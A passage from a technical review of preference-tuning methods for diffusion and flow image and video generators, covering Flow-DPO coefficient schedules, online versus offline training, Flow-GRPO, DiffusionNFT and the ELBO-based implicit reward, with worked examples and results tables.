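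The main explanation leaves out that β_t also multiplies the gradient, which has the opposite effect at high noise. When training begins, the gradient with respect to the error difference in square brackets has magnitude β_t/4. With β = 500 and t = 0.9, that is 125 for a constant β and 1.25 under the schedule. But the schedule also allows a larger eventual change, by the same factor of a hundred. To reach a margin of 3, where a pair is nearly settled, the error difference has to reach 0.012 with a constant β and 1.2 with the schedule.

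Which effect dominates depends on how long training runs. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, studied the same conflict in language models. He assumes that training in effect stops once the gradient on a pair falls below some tolerance τ. The log-probability margin reached by then, before multiplication by β, is

(1/β) log( β/τ − 1 ), for β > 2τ

For β below 2τ, the model stays at its starting point. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β grows further. Experiments on a four-billion-parameter model follow this pattern. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the model barely changed at the smallest values of β.

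If each timestep behaved like a separate run, the schedule would leave the highest-noise steps almost unchanged, and the largest departure would be at a lower noise level. Kruzhilov notes that adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect. They would help less here, because their running averages mix all the timesteps and so cannot restore the balance between them.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how far the tuned model had moved from the reference at each timestep, so they have no direct evidence that it moved too far at high noise. They found that a constant β gave better text alignment than the schedule across a range of β values, which makes it unlikely that the schedule failed only because it cuts the average coefficient to a third. But this result does not separate the effect of the lower average from the effect of moving too far at high noise, since both follow from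 the shape of the schedule.

Their other results are more consistent with a weak gradient than with overfitting. High-noise steps determine the overall layout, and probably much of what a video depicts, so weak training at those steps should hurt text alignment most. Overfitting to the text-alignment labels should have raised the score from the reward model that produced them, at least at first, but that score was lower under the schedule.

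Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate experiment, where they steered the untuned generator during sampling by adding the gradient of a reward to its velocity at each step. When they rewarded visual and motion quality equally and gave text alignment no weight, the win rates on VideoGen-Eval were 86.43% for visual quality, 93.23% for motion quality and 26.65% for text alignment. Flow-DPO with the schedule scored 88.44%, 91.23% and 28.14%. These similar results are consistent with Flow-DPO having learned the preferences for visual and motion quality but not the one for text alignment. That would also explain why text alignment fell well below 50% instead of staying there, since pursuing the other two rewards seems to reduce it.

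Ma and colleagues provide evidence on the gradient effect alone. They tuned a small flow model of 32 × 32 images by online reinforcement learning and changed the weighting by drawing some timesteps more often than others, which alters how much training each noise level receives without loosening any tie to the reference model there. Rewards for semantic content, such as whether the image resembles a car, generally did best with strong emphasis on high noise. A reward for matching the edges in reference images did best near the t² weights. For several rewards, moving from constant to t² weights also substantially reduced the loss of image quality during training. A constant β may therefore still give high-noise steps too little weight, though these results come from a different loss and a far smaller model. On three of the six rewards, a schedule that shifted from high noise towards low noise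 beat every fixed weighting they tried.

A direct test would separate the two roles of β_t, which are tying the model to the reference model and scaling the gradient. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum as DPO, in which β no longer multiplies the gradient. Applying this loss at each timestep of Flow-DPO would keep the tie loose at high noise while restoring the gradient. If artefacts persisted, that would support the explanation that they arise because the model departs too far from the reference model.

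### The coefficient in later work

Later papers mostly use a constant coefficient, though their formulas do not always show it. *ColorFLUX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes FLUX to colour old photographs. It gives the loss with β_t = β(1 − t)², but adds that earlier work got better results from a constant, and its training details report a fixed β of 1,000. This is more naturally read as a constant coefficient, though it could be the β inside the schedule.

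*ColorFLUX* does not compare the two schedules, but it does compare DPO with SFT, using pairs that needed no human labels. The winner is a colour photograph, and the loser is the same photograph faded by altering its brightness and reducing its contrast and saturation. On real old photographs, a vision-language model scored colour richness at 67.8 before this stage, 73.1 after SFT and 77.8 after DPO with a wide range of fading throughout training. A separate DPO run that began with strong fading and then moved to milder fading reached 80.4. As in the video experiments, training with the losers thus improved on imitating the winners alone.

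A constant coefficient does not rule out reward hacking. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) find that Flow-DPO with a constant β can still move outputs away from anything the pretrained model would produce. They attribute this to the loss subtracting the loser's error. In their main synthetic test, Flow-DPO scored 0.629 on a measure that combines preference with staying near the original data, and adding ordinary training on the winners raised the score to 0.857. Their theorem is more general but weaker than this diagnosis, since it shows only that, under any loss, an update leaves the pretrained model's range of outputs if any component of the update points out of that range.

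*FlowCPO* (2026) describes an objective that restrains the same term by penalising the squared distance between the trained model's velocity and an older copy's on noised losers. Liu and colleagues also found that too much training with Flow-DPO badly damaged their model, so they relied on LoRA. The constant β made reward hacking less severe in their runs but did not remove its cause.

### What remains of the likelihood ratio

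The (1 − t)² factor comes from the practice of weighting all noise errors equally, which already departs from the ELBO. Dropping the factor therefore doesn't remove a weighting that the theory requires.

The exact weight follows from a derivation by Li and colleagues in *Linear-DPO*. They add noise of variance g² at each step of the flow sampler and correct the velocity so that the distribution at every timestep stays the same. The log-ratio of the trained and reference models then reduces to velocity errors with the weight

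(1/(2g²)) ( 1 + g²(1 − t)/(2t) )²

The size of g is a free choice. Setting g² = 2t/(1 − t) matches forward noising and gives a weight of (1 − t)/t. Any other value gives a larger weight. In practice, Li and colleagues set the weight to a constant, as others do.

The likelihood weight (1 − t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.9. Like the translated schedule, it falls to zero at pure noise, but it grows without limit as t approaches 0. Neither version of Flow-DPO uses this weight, so neither compares ELBOs of the finished videos. The constant-weight version is further from doing so because its weight does not fall as noise increases. Moving away from the likelihood weights coincided with better samples, as it did for Ho and colleagues' images.

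The constant version does keep a likelihood reading of another kind. The ELBO of a sample already noised to level s contains only the timesteps above s. Suppose one adds up these partial ELBOs over all s, giving each a weight of 1/(1 − s)². The error at timestep t then enters through every s below t, with a total weight of

∫_0^t ds/(1 − s)² = t/(1 − t)

A constant β has weight t/(1 − t) relative to the likelihood weight (1 − t)/t. Because this relative weight rises with t, the implicit reward averaged over timesteps is a weighted sum of ELBO differences for noised copies of the sample, with the largest weights on the noisiest copies. The (1 − t)² schedule can't be written as such a sum with positive weights, because that requires a relative weight that never falls, and its relative weight, t(1 − t), rises and then falls. A constant β therefore rewards the model mainly for assigning more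 probability to the winner's coarse content, which survives heavy noise, and less for its fine detail.

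## The case for sampling from the model during training

A model trained on a fixed set of pairs learns only about the outputs in that set, which may not include the best output for a prompt. Online training samples new outputs from the model as it changes, so the data can improve along with the model. The theory behind this argument comes from work on language models, where researchers discuss it in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data source represents the outputs an ideal model would produce.

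### What pairs of A and B leave open

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and β = 1. Each output's probability under the optimal model is its reference probability times exp(reward), rescaled so that the three probabilities sum to one.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
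| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.47 |

The optimal model produces C nearly half the time. Suppose that the dataset contains only pairs of A and B. Given enough labels, DPO learns that B's reward is higher by 1, which fixes the ratio of B to A at 1.77. The loss has no term for C, so a model that produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.36, 0.63 and 0.01 has the same loss as the optimal model. So does a model that produces C 90% of the time, if it keeps the same ratio of B to A. But the model that rarely produces C has an average reward of 0.68, compared with 2.70 for the optimal model and 0.44 for the reference model.

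*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. If a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any other model that keeps the same probability ratios among the outputs in the data, however it spreads the remaining probability. The paper also shows that a gradient step does not change the log-probability of an output that never appears in the data. In the example, C's probability would stay at about 0.01.

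That result treats each output separately, whereas in a neural network all outputs share the same weights. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that sharing can help, using an example in which one output's features lie halfway between those of two others. If B's features lay halfway between those of A and C, a model that learned that B beats A by 1 would infer that C beats A by 2. C's probability would then rise to 0.04, still far short of 0.47. The same inference would raise C's probability even if C were a bad output, because no pair in the data could correct it.

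Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs a stronger coverage condition than RLHF. DPO needs global coverage, which means that no candidate model may give any output a probability more than some fixed multiple of the reference model's. Without it, DPO can learn the rewards accurately on everything the reference model produces and still return a model with an infinite KL divergence from the reference. RLHF with bounded rewards needs this limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so its guarantee is never worse and can be much better. The infinite divergence arises when the reference model gives some output zero probability. A diffusion model with a random sampler gives every image some positive density, so for images the danger is a very large divergence.

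In this theorem, RLHF learns its reward model from the same fixed pairs as DPO. Its advantage comes from measuring the KL penalty on the current model's own samples, which needs no new human labels. Song and colleagues tested this by adding such a penalty to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. One reason to sample from the model during training is therefore to keep it closer to the reference model.

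### What fresh samples add, and when they fail

Online training can't learn about C until the model produces it. Only 21% of groups of 24 samples from the reference model contain C. From the other groups, the method can learn only about A and B, as in the offline case.

The advantage comes after C has appeared. If an update raises C's probability to 0.05, 71% of groups will contain it, and at 0.10, 92% will. In a fixed set of pairs drawn from the reference model, the share containing C stays at about 2%.

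Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how much this effect is worth. They compare offline DPO with a version that repeatedly samples pairs from the current model, has them labelled, and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch. Let K measure how poorly the starting model covers the target, let R bound the size of the parameters, and let ε be the permitted error in them. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of pairs needed is

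offline: K/ε²

online: the larger of R²/ε² and K ln(R/ε)

With K = 1,000, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, this gives 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,400 online. Both methods must first search for C, which takes on the order of K pairs, before they can learn reliably. Online sampling reduces the number of pairs needed after that to become accurate.

The offline figure is for the worst case, and the analysis assumes a simple linear model with labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Kim, Yun and colleagues also show that if half of each batch comes from a distribution chosen before training to cover the features evenly, two rounds of sampling are enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on K. The theory thus supports mixing prepared and fresh data at least as strongly as it supports purely online sampling.

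Finding rare outputs may become harder as image generators improve. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that models that follow prompts more precisely produce less varied images from the same prompt. It therefore trains a language model alongside the generator to rewrite each prompt in several ways, which makes the group of sampled images more varied.

### How Flow-GRPO works

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from language models, to flow models. Several of them had introduced Flow-DPO earlier that year. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), research on GRPO has grown rapidly since mid-2025 and now extends to video, speech and 3D generation.

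Flow-GRPO treats denoising as a sequence of decisions, as D3PO does, with a numerical reward for the finished image.

The usual sampler for a flow model doesn't suit this scheme because it is deterministic. Once it has drawn the starting noise, every later state follows, so there are no alternative decisions to compare. The method also needs the probability of each step, which is expensive to compute for a deterministic sampler. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the sampler with a random one that keeps the same distribution of noisy images at every timestep, as *Linear-DPO* also does:

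x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ [ v_θ + (σ_t²/(2t)) ε_θ ] + σ_t √Δ z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise, σ_t sets its strength, and ε_θ = x_t + (1 − t) v_θ is the noise implied by the velocity prediction. With σ_t = 0 this is the ordinary sampler. Otherwise each step removes a little more of the predicted noise and adds fresh noise in its place. For small steps the two changes balance, provided the velocity prediction is accurate. The fresh noise gives each step a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute and, as with D3PO, no ELBO is needed.

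For each prompt the model generates a group of 24 images. The advantage of an image measures how far its reward R_i lies above or below the group's average:

A_i = ( R_i − group mean ) / group standard deviation

In a group with 14 copies of A, nine of B and one of C, the rewards from the example above give advantages of about −0.56 for A, 0.40 for B and 4.26 for C. If C had not appeared and there were 15 copies of A, B's advantage would have been 1.29. A single rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, and it also lowers the advantage of outputs that had seemed good. DPO on the same group would need someone to choose which images to pair.

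Training then raises the probability of every step that led to an image with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated the image. For each step, the method maximises

min( ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A_i ) − β KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, for a small δ. Once a step's probability moves beyond this range in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain. The KL term restrains the model as it does in the reward objective, and for Gaussian steps it reduces to a weighted squared distance between the trained and reference velocities. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) criticises the clipping because ρ comes from a single random step, which makes it a noisy measure of how far the model has moved. *Flow-DPPO* instead limits the exact KL divergence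 between the old and new step distributions.

The remaining obstacle is the time sampling takes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Liu and colleagues tuned, normally takes 40 steps per image. They used 10 steps during training and 40 for testing. The training images had faults such as blurred details and shifted colours, but their ranking within a group was still informative. The change made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Using five steps brought no consistent further gain.

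The amount of noise in the sampler also mattered. When there was too little, the images in a group covered few alternatives and the reward rose slowly, but too much noise degraded the images until the rewards fell to zero and training failed.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with the 0.84 that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The largest gains came where the starting model was weak. Its score for placing objects in the right positions rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and its counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95. The reward gave partial credit, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scored higher than an image with one. This helps online learning because even when no image in a group is fully correct, some are closer than others.

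The training prompts came from the scripts that generate GenEval prompts, though the team removed any prompts that matched the test set. The model might therefore have learned this style of prompt without getting better at composition in general. Two further tests suggest otherwise. On 20 types of object absent from training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. In a counting test, the model trained on prompts for two to four objects, and its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, though more than half of those images were still wrong.

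In the text-rendering task, each prompt asked for a sign with particular words on it. The reward depended on the number of character changes needed to correct the text in the image. Accuracy on this measure rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method at about the same time and applied it to both diffusion and flow models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365. The paper's version of DPO reached only 0.241, even though it also trained on fresh samples. Sampling from the current model is therefore not enough to explain the gain, and how a method uses the samples also matters. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO also outperformed both offline and online Flow-DPO.

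### Quality and diversity without the KL term

A model trained online can learn to produce images that exploit faults in the reward. To measure this, Liu and colleagues trained each model with and without the KL term and tested both versions on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks. The table shows the score on the trained task, then the DrawBench scores for DeQA, which rates distortion and other low-level damage, and ImageReward. The PickScore values are multiplied by 100.

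| Training reward | KL term | Trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |

Without the KL term, the GenEval model counted and placed objects just as well, but its images looked much worse. An object detector can recognise a giraffe in an ugly picture, so the reward did not penalise ugliness. Image quality also fell in the text-rendering task, but by less.

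With PickScore, average quality held up, but variety collapsed. The model produced a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical images. Scoring images individually cannot reveal this failure, because each image may be good on its own.

The KL term largely prevented both problems but made training longer. Liu and colleagues found that stopping early was not an adequate substitute, because the model trained with the KL term eventually reached the same high reward as without it while keeping its image quality. They still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

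Xue and colleagues, by contrast, omit the KL term by default because it made little difference in their experiments. They still found reward hacking. Training on HPSv2.1 alone tended to give images an unnatural, oily look, and it lowered FLUX's GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added a reward for matching the prompt, the score rose to 0.687. Online training therefore needs something to protect the qualities that the reward doesn't measure, either a reference model or other rewards.

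### DiffusionNFT: fresh samples without sampling chains in the loss

Flow-GRPO uses its sampling chains both to generate images and to compute the training loss. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them only to generate images. It samples images from a recent version of the model, scores them and discards the chains. Like Diffusion-DPO, it then trains on forward-noised copies of the finished images. Any sampler can supply the images, including fast deterministic ones.

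The method first converts each image's reward into a number r between 0 and 1. An image with the average reward of its group gets 0.5, better images get more and worse ones less. It then noises the image to a random timestep and compares the model's velocity v_θ with v_old, the velocity predicted by the version that generated the image. From these it forms two further predictions:

v_plus = v_old + b ( v_θ − v_old )

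v_minus = v_old − b ( v_θ − v_old )

Zheng and colleagues call these the implicit positive and negative policies. They are implicit because there is only one network to train, and both predictions follow from its output. The coefficient b sets how far the trained model has to move: the smaller it is, the larger the change that the loss demands. With v as the true velocity for the noised image, the loss is

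r ‖v_plus − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_minus − v‖²

For a good image, the first term dominates, and v_θ moves towards the velocity that leads to that image. For a bad image, the loss instead trains v_minus to predict the true velocity. Since v_minus lies on the opposite side of v_old from v_θ, this moves v_θ away from the bad image.

Expanding the squares makes the effect clearer. If d = v_θ − v_old is the change in the model's prediction and e = v − v_old is the old prediction's error, the loss equals

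b² ‖d‖² − 2b (2r − 1) d·e + ‖e‖²

The middle term pulls d towards e when r is above 0.5 and towards −e when r is below 0.5. The first term penalises large changes, so even for the worst image the loss is minimised at a finite step, d = −e/b. Diffusion-DPO does not limit the step for losing images in this way.

The negative images were essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term and trained only towards good images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Training was also more stable with more weight on high-noise steps, and a weight of 1 − t led to collapse. Similarly, in the Flow-DPO experiments, a schedule that gave little weight to high noise damaged text alignment.

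DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. Zheng and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in training time, depending on the task.

Flow-GRPO computes the probability of each sampling step, but this result shows that a method can learn from the current model's samples without doing so. It also shows that forward noising works for online data as well as for stored pairs. The case for online sampling therefore does not depend on Flow-GRPO's random sampler or its loss. Zheng and colleagues see avoiding likelihood estimates as an advantage, while Choi and colleagues study how much the choice of estimate matters.

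### Why the same model starts at 0.24 and at 0.63

The two GenEval baselines belong to the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The difference comes from classifier-free guidance (CFG), a sampling method that runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

v_CFG = v_unprompted + w ( v_prompted − v_unprompted ), with w > 1

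The model scores 0.24 on GenEval without CFG and 0.63 with it. For text rendering, the scores are 0.12 and 0.59. Flow-GRPO keeps CFG throughout, so its GenEval gain is measured from 0.63, while Zheng and colleagues drop CFG in both training and testing, so theirs is measured from 0.24.

The raw gains, 0.74 and 0.32, therefore overstate how much more effective DiffusionNFT is, because more than half of its gain only restores what CFG provides without training. The final scores, 0.98 and 0.95, are much closer. DiffusionNFT does have the practical advantage that its tuned model needs one denoiser evaluation per sampling step instead of two. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) warn more generally, in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, that an improvement under one inference budget does not always carry over to another.

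Zheng and colleagues also trained a single model on five rewards in turn, again without CFG. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering. Its ImageReward score was 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the untuned model with CFG, although ImageReward was not one of the training rewards. The Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward, were less balanced. The version trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, below the untuned model's 0.63. A high score after online training may therefore come from a model that does well on little else, unless the training covered several goals.

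### Where offline training should fall behind

If the argument for online training is right, online training should have its largest advantage on tasks that a program can check and that the starting model seldom gets right. Positioning objects is a good example, because the starting model scores only 0.24 on it. If each image had an independent 24% chance of being correct, both images in a random pair would be wrong 58% of the time. A label on such a pair can record which image looks better, but it gives the model no example of a correct one. A group of 24 images would almost always contain a correct one, and a program could identify it without human labelling.

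An offline dataset could also be built by sampling large groups from the starting model and keeping the best and worst images. This would remove much of online training's initial advantage, but later online batches would still differ because, as the model improves, its groups contain more successes and it can work on harder prompts. Online training will also struggle when successes are very rare, unless the reward gives partial credit. If only one image in 1,000 succeeds, a group of 24 contains a success about 2% of the time.

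The gap should also widen as training continues. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the model orders that pair correctly, and stored pairs become less relevant as the model moves away from the images in them. Fresh samples contain the errors the model still makes. Zheng and colleagues varied how quickly they updated the model that generates the samples, and their results are consistent with this. Very slow updates, which make training nearly offline, were stable but improved the model too slowly to be practical. When they replaced the sampling model after every iteration, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed. They got the best results by starting with fast updates and slowing them down later.

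The argument for online training requires samples that follow the model's progress, but they do not have to come from the latest version of the model. *OP-GRPO* (2026) adapts Flow-GRPO to learn from samples that earlier versions generated. It matched or exceeded Flow-GRPO's results after 1,150 training steps, compared with 1,600 for Flow-GRPO.

Offline training is least useful against errors that appear only during tuning. If a model begins to produce oily textures or repeat one style, images stored before training are unlikely to contain the fault, and a DPO loss on those images can keep falling while the outputs get worse. Images sampled during training do show the fault, but they can help correct it only if the reward or the KL term penalises it. Flow-GRPO's GenEval model lost image quality even though a detector scored its new images throughout training, because the detector did not measure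 quality.

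## Is the denoising error at a single timestep a sound reward?

If the implicit reward works as intended, tuning should improve a model's denoising more on winners than on losers. Kang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set, using the official Diffusion-DPO release of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The winner had the higher timestep-wise reward in 48.3% of the pairs, which is no better than guessing. Training had still improved the model's images, which scored higher on PickScore than the untuned model's for 77.8% of test prompts.

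This reward approximates the log-likelihood ratio in the original DPO loss. The method replaces log-likelihoods with ELBOs and estimates each ELBO from a single timestep. It applies the same coefficient to errors of very different sizes. It also adds random noise to the images instead of retracing the path the model followed to generate them.

### The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood

Let q(x_(1:T)|x_0) be the distribution of forward-noising chains from an image x_0, and leave out the prompt for brevity. For any chain, the rules of conditional probability give

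p_θ(x_0) = p_θ(x_(0:T)) / p_θ(x_(1:T)|x_0)

Taking logs, adding and subtracting log q(x_(1:T)|x_0), and averaging over forward-noising chains turns this into

log p_θ(x_0) = E_q[ log( p_θ(x_(0:T)) / q(x_(1:T)|x_0) ) ] + KL( q(x_(1:T)|x_0) ‖ p_θ(x_(1:T)|x_0) )

The first term on the right is the ELBO. The second is the gap, G_θ(x_0), which is never negative. Subtracting the same identity for the reference model gives

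log( p_θ(x_0) / p_ref(x_0) ) = [ ELBO_θ(x_0) − ELBO_ref(x_0) ] + [ G_θ(x_0) − G_ref(x_0) ]

Diffusion-DPO keeps the first bracket and drops the second. Since DPO compares a winner with a loser, the preference margin is then wrong by

β ( [ G_θ(x_w) − G_ref(x_w) ] − [ G_θ(x_l) − G_ref(x_l) ] )

This error is zero if training changes the gap by the same amount on both images, even when all four gaps are large. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and can grow as the models become more different.

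A gap is small when the model's own paths to an image resemble forward noising. With many small sampling steps, this happens when the denoiser predicts the average noise over the images that the model itself would generate. A well-trained reference model comes close, because it is trained to predict the average over real images and its outputs resemble real images. Preference training does not preserve this property, because it raises the denoising error on losers, and the resulting predictions need not be the correct average for any set of images.

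For example, suppose that both reference gaps are zero. Training raises the winner's ELBO by 2 and lowers the loser's by 3, while the winner's gap grows to 0.5 and the loser's to 2.5. The margin computed from the ELBOs is 5β. The winner's true log-likelihood has risen by 2.5 and the loser's has fallen by only 0.5, so the true margin is 3β. Most of the drop in the loser's ELBO comes from its wider gap, but the loss counts all of it as a drop in log-likelihood.

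The error is probably in this direction, since the loss worsens denoising mainly on losers, but the identity doesn't show how large the error is in a real model. ELBO estimates have worked well in online training, so the gap alone doesn't make them unusable.

### One timestep in place of the average

Diffusion-DPO applies the log-sigmoid to the margin at each timestep instead of to the average margin. Suppose a pair has margins of +4 and −2 at two equally likely timesteps. The average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The separate losses are 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07.

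The gradients differ even more. They are scaled by the factor 1 − sigmoid(margin), which is 0.27 at both timesteps when the margin is averaged. With separate losses, the factor is 0.02 at the first timestep and 0.88 at the second, so nearly all the training on this pair goes to the timestep where the model has the order wrong.

The loss pushes the model towards a margin between the winner and the loser at the sampled timestep, which is useful if the winner is better at that timestep. But suppose that two images have the same layout and differ only in sharpness. At a high-noise step, almost none of that difference remains in the noised images, so there is little to prefer, yet the loss still pushes for a margin. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prioritize Denoising Steps on Diffusion Model Preference Alignment* that a preference between two finished images need not hold between their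 noised versions. They add that when the images are almost pure noise, pushing the model away from the loser may reduce diversity without improving alignment.

The margins of +4 and −2 could also arise by chance. Suppose that the true margin is 1 at every timestep and that the random noise in each draw shifts the estimate up or down by 3. The average loss is again 1.07. Most of it now comes from the noise in the estimate and says nothing about how well the model orders the pair. For small errors, the excess loss is about

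½ × sigmoid(m) × ( 1 − sigmoid(m) ) × variance

where m is the true margin. The loss thus penalises variable margins as well as wrong ones, and a model can lower this part of it by staying close to the reference.

Noise in the estimate can also lower the measured accuracy. If the estimated margin has a mean of 1 and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw ranks the pair correctly only 63% of the time. Averaging eight independent draws would raise this to 83%. Some of the poor accuracy that Kang and colleagues measured may therefore come from noisy estimates of the reward, but only if the average margin on new pairs is small compared with the noise.

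*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) studies the same problem in diffusion language models. These models learn to fill in tokens that have been hidden at random, whereas image models learn to remove Gaussian noise. They also have an ELBO instead of an exact likelihood. The paper's method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization, puts an estimate of the whole ELBO difference inside the log-sigmoid. Random error in that estimate biases the loss and makes the gradient noisier. The paper bounds both effects in terms of the estimate's variance, then reduces the variance without biasing the ELBO estimate.

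One way to reduce the variance is to use more random draws per answer. For a fixed number of draws, the paper finds it best to spread them over different timesteps, with one masked copy of the text at each. It also uses the same timesteps and masks for the trained and reference models, so that variation common to both cancels. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model scored higher than its predecessor, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, by 4.7 points on the mathematics test GSM8K and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. Those gains combine the effects of preference training and lower variance, so they don't show how much the lower variance contributed.

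Diffusion-DPO already gives both models the same noised image, so it benefits from shared draws, but it uses only one timestep per pair. Averaging gradients over a large batch of 2,048 pairs makes the update less noisy but leaves the excess loss on each pair unchanged. Reducing that excess requires averaging several draws per pair before applying the log-sigmoid. In the example above, eight draws would cut it from 0.76 to about 0.11 but take eight times the compute per pair.

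### The reward is smaller at high noise

Kang and colleagues next measured how the implicit reward varies with noise level. They divided the timesteps into ten equal intervals, drew 500 validation pairs for each, and computed the reward's average size. It was much smaller at high noise. In a later version of the study, they also measured accuracy by interval, which was lower at high noise too. Both measurements used a model trained with their own method of updating the reference model.

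The difference in size arises largely because the network predicts noise. When the input is almost pure noise, the network can estimate the noise well without knowing much about the image, so its error is small and leaves little room for improvement. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.5 at a low-noise step and 0.02 at a high-noise step, and training reduces the winner's error by 2% at both. With a coefficient of 2,500, the improvement adds 25 to the margin at low noise and 1 at high noise. The loss on the pair therefore saturates at low noise long before it does at high noise, where the sampling chain determines the layout.

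Kang and colleagues try two corrections. One draws high-noise steps more often, from a distribution whose probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step towards low noise. The other restores the timestep weight that earlier implementations had treated as a constant:

λ(t) = 1 + a × norm( σ_t / α_t )

Here σ_t / α_t is the ratio of noise to signal in the noised image, norm rescales this ratio over the timesteps, and a is 1 or 2. The weight is largest at high noise and never falls below 1, because it also multiplies β and too small a value would allow the model to degenerate.

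These corrections assume that the reward is inaccurate at high noise because the model has learned too little there. Shi and colleagues' objection suggests instead that the noised images contain too little to learn from. If so, giving high noise levels extra weight would mostly amplify label errors. The interval measurements fit both explanations. Repeating the accuracy test on each interval after reweighting would help to tell which is right.

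### Updating the reference model

The third part of the method controls how far the model can move. Every 32, 64 or 128 updates, the current model replaces the reference model. This resets the margins to zero, so pairs that had stopped contributing to training start contributing again. To keep the model from degenerating, Kang and colleagues freeze the reference once it reaches a set distance from the pretrained model.

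They estimate that distance as the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a few winners from the training batch. The estimate stands in for a KL divergence, which can't be negative, but it sometimes comes out negative, so they take its absolute value. The negative values are a reminder that a difference in denoising error is only a rough substitute for a difference in probability.

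The choice of limit matters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with a limit of 0.005 won 78.8% of comparisons with the untuned model on average, compared with 74.8% for a limit of 0.001 and 71.5% for a limit of 0.025.

The table gives percentage win rates against the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the aesthetic score rates the image without reference to the prompt. Diffusion-KTO learns from single images marked good or bad rather than from pairs, and DSPO brings preferences into the score-matching form of diffusion training.

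| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 77.76 | 69.28 | 56.92 | 66.96 | 64.60 | 67.10 |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 80.40 | 72.04 | 60.96 | 64.36 | 69.16 | 69.38 |
| SFT on winners | 79.96 | 84.16 | 59.28 | 82.36 | 78.00 | 76.75 |
| Diffusion-KTO, released model | 80.84 | 85.80 | 59.76 | 77.00 | 78.88 | 76.46 |
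| DSPO | 81.44 | 84.48 | 60.32 | 79.48 | 78.88 | 76.92 |
| Diffusion-DPO with all three changes | 89.96 | 83.84 | 64.56 | 78.04 | 77.76 | 78.83 |

Standard Diffusion-DPO does worse on average than SFT, which ignores the losers. Diffusion-DPO is slightly ahead on PickScore and CLIP but far behind on the other three measures. With all three changes, it overtakes SFT, but mainly on PickScore. Its average lead is 2.1 points here, 5.9 on PartiPrompts and 0.3 on HPDv2.

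Direct comparisons give similar results. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the modified method's images beat SFT's 55.9% of the time on average. The win rate was 71.7% by PickScore, but close to even by HPSv2 (50.4%) and the aesthetic score (49.0%). Against standard Diffusion-DPO, the average win rate was 67.0%. Reward models made all these judgements, so the results don't show how strongly people would prefer the modified method's images.

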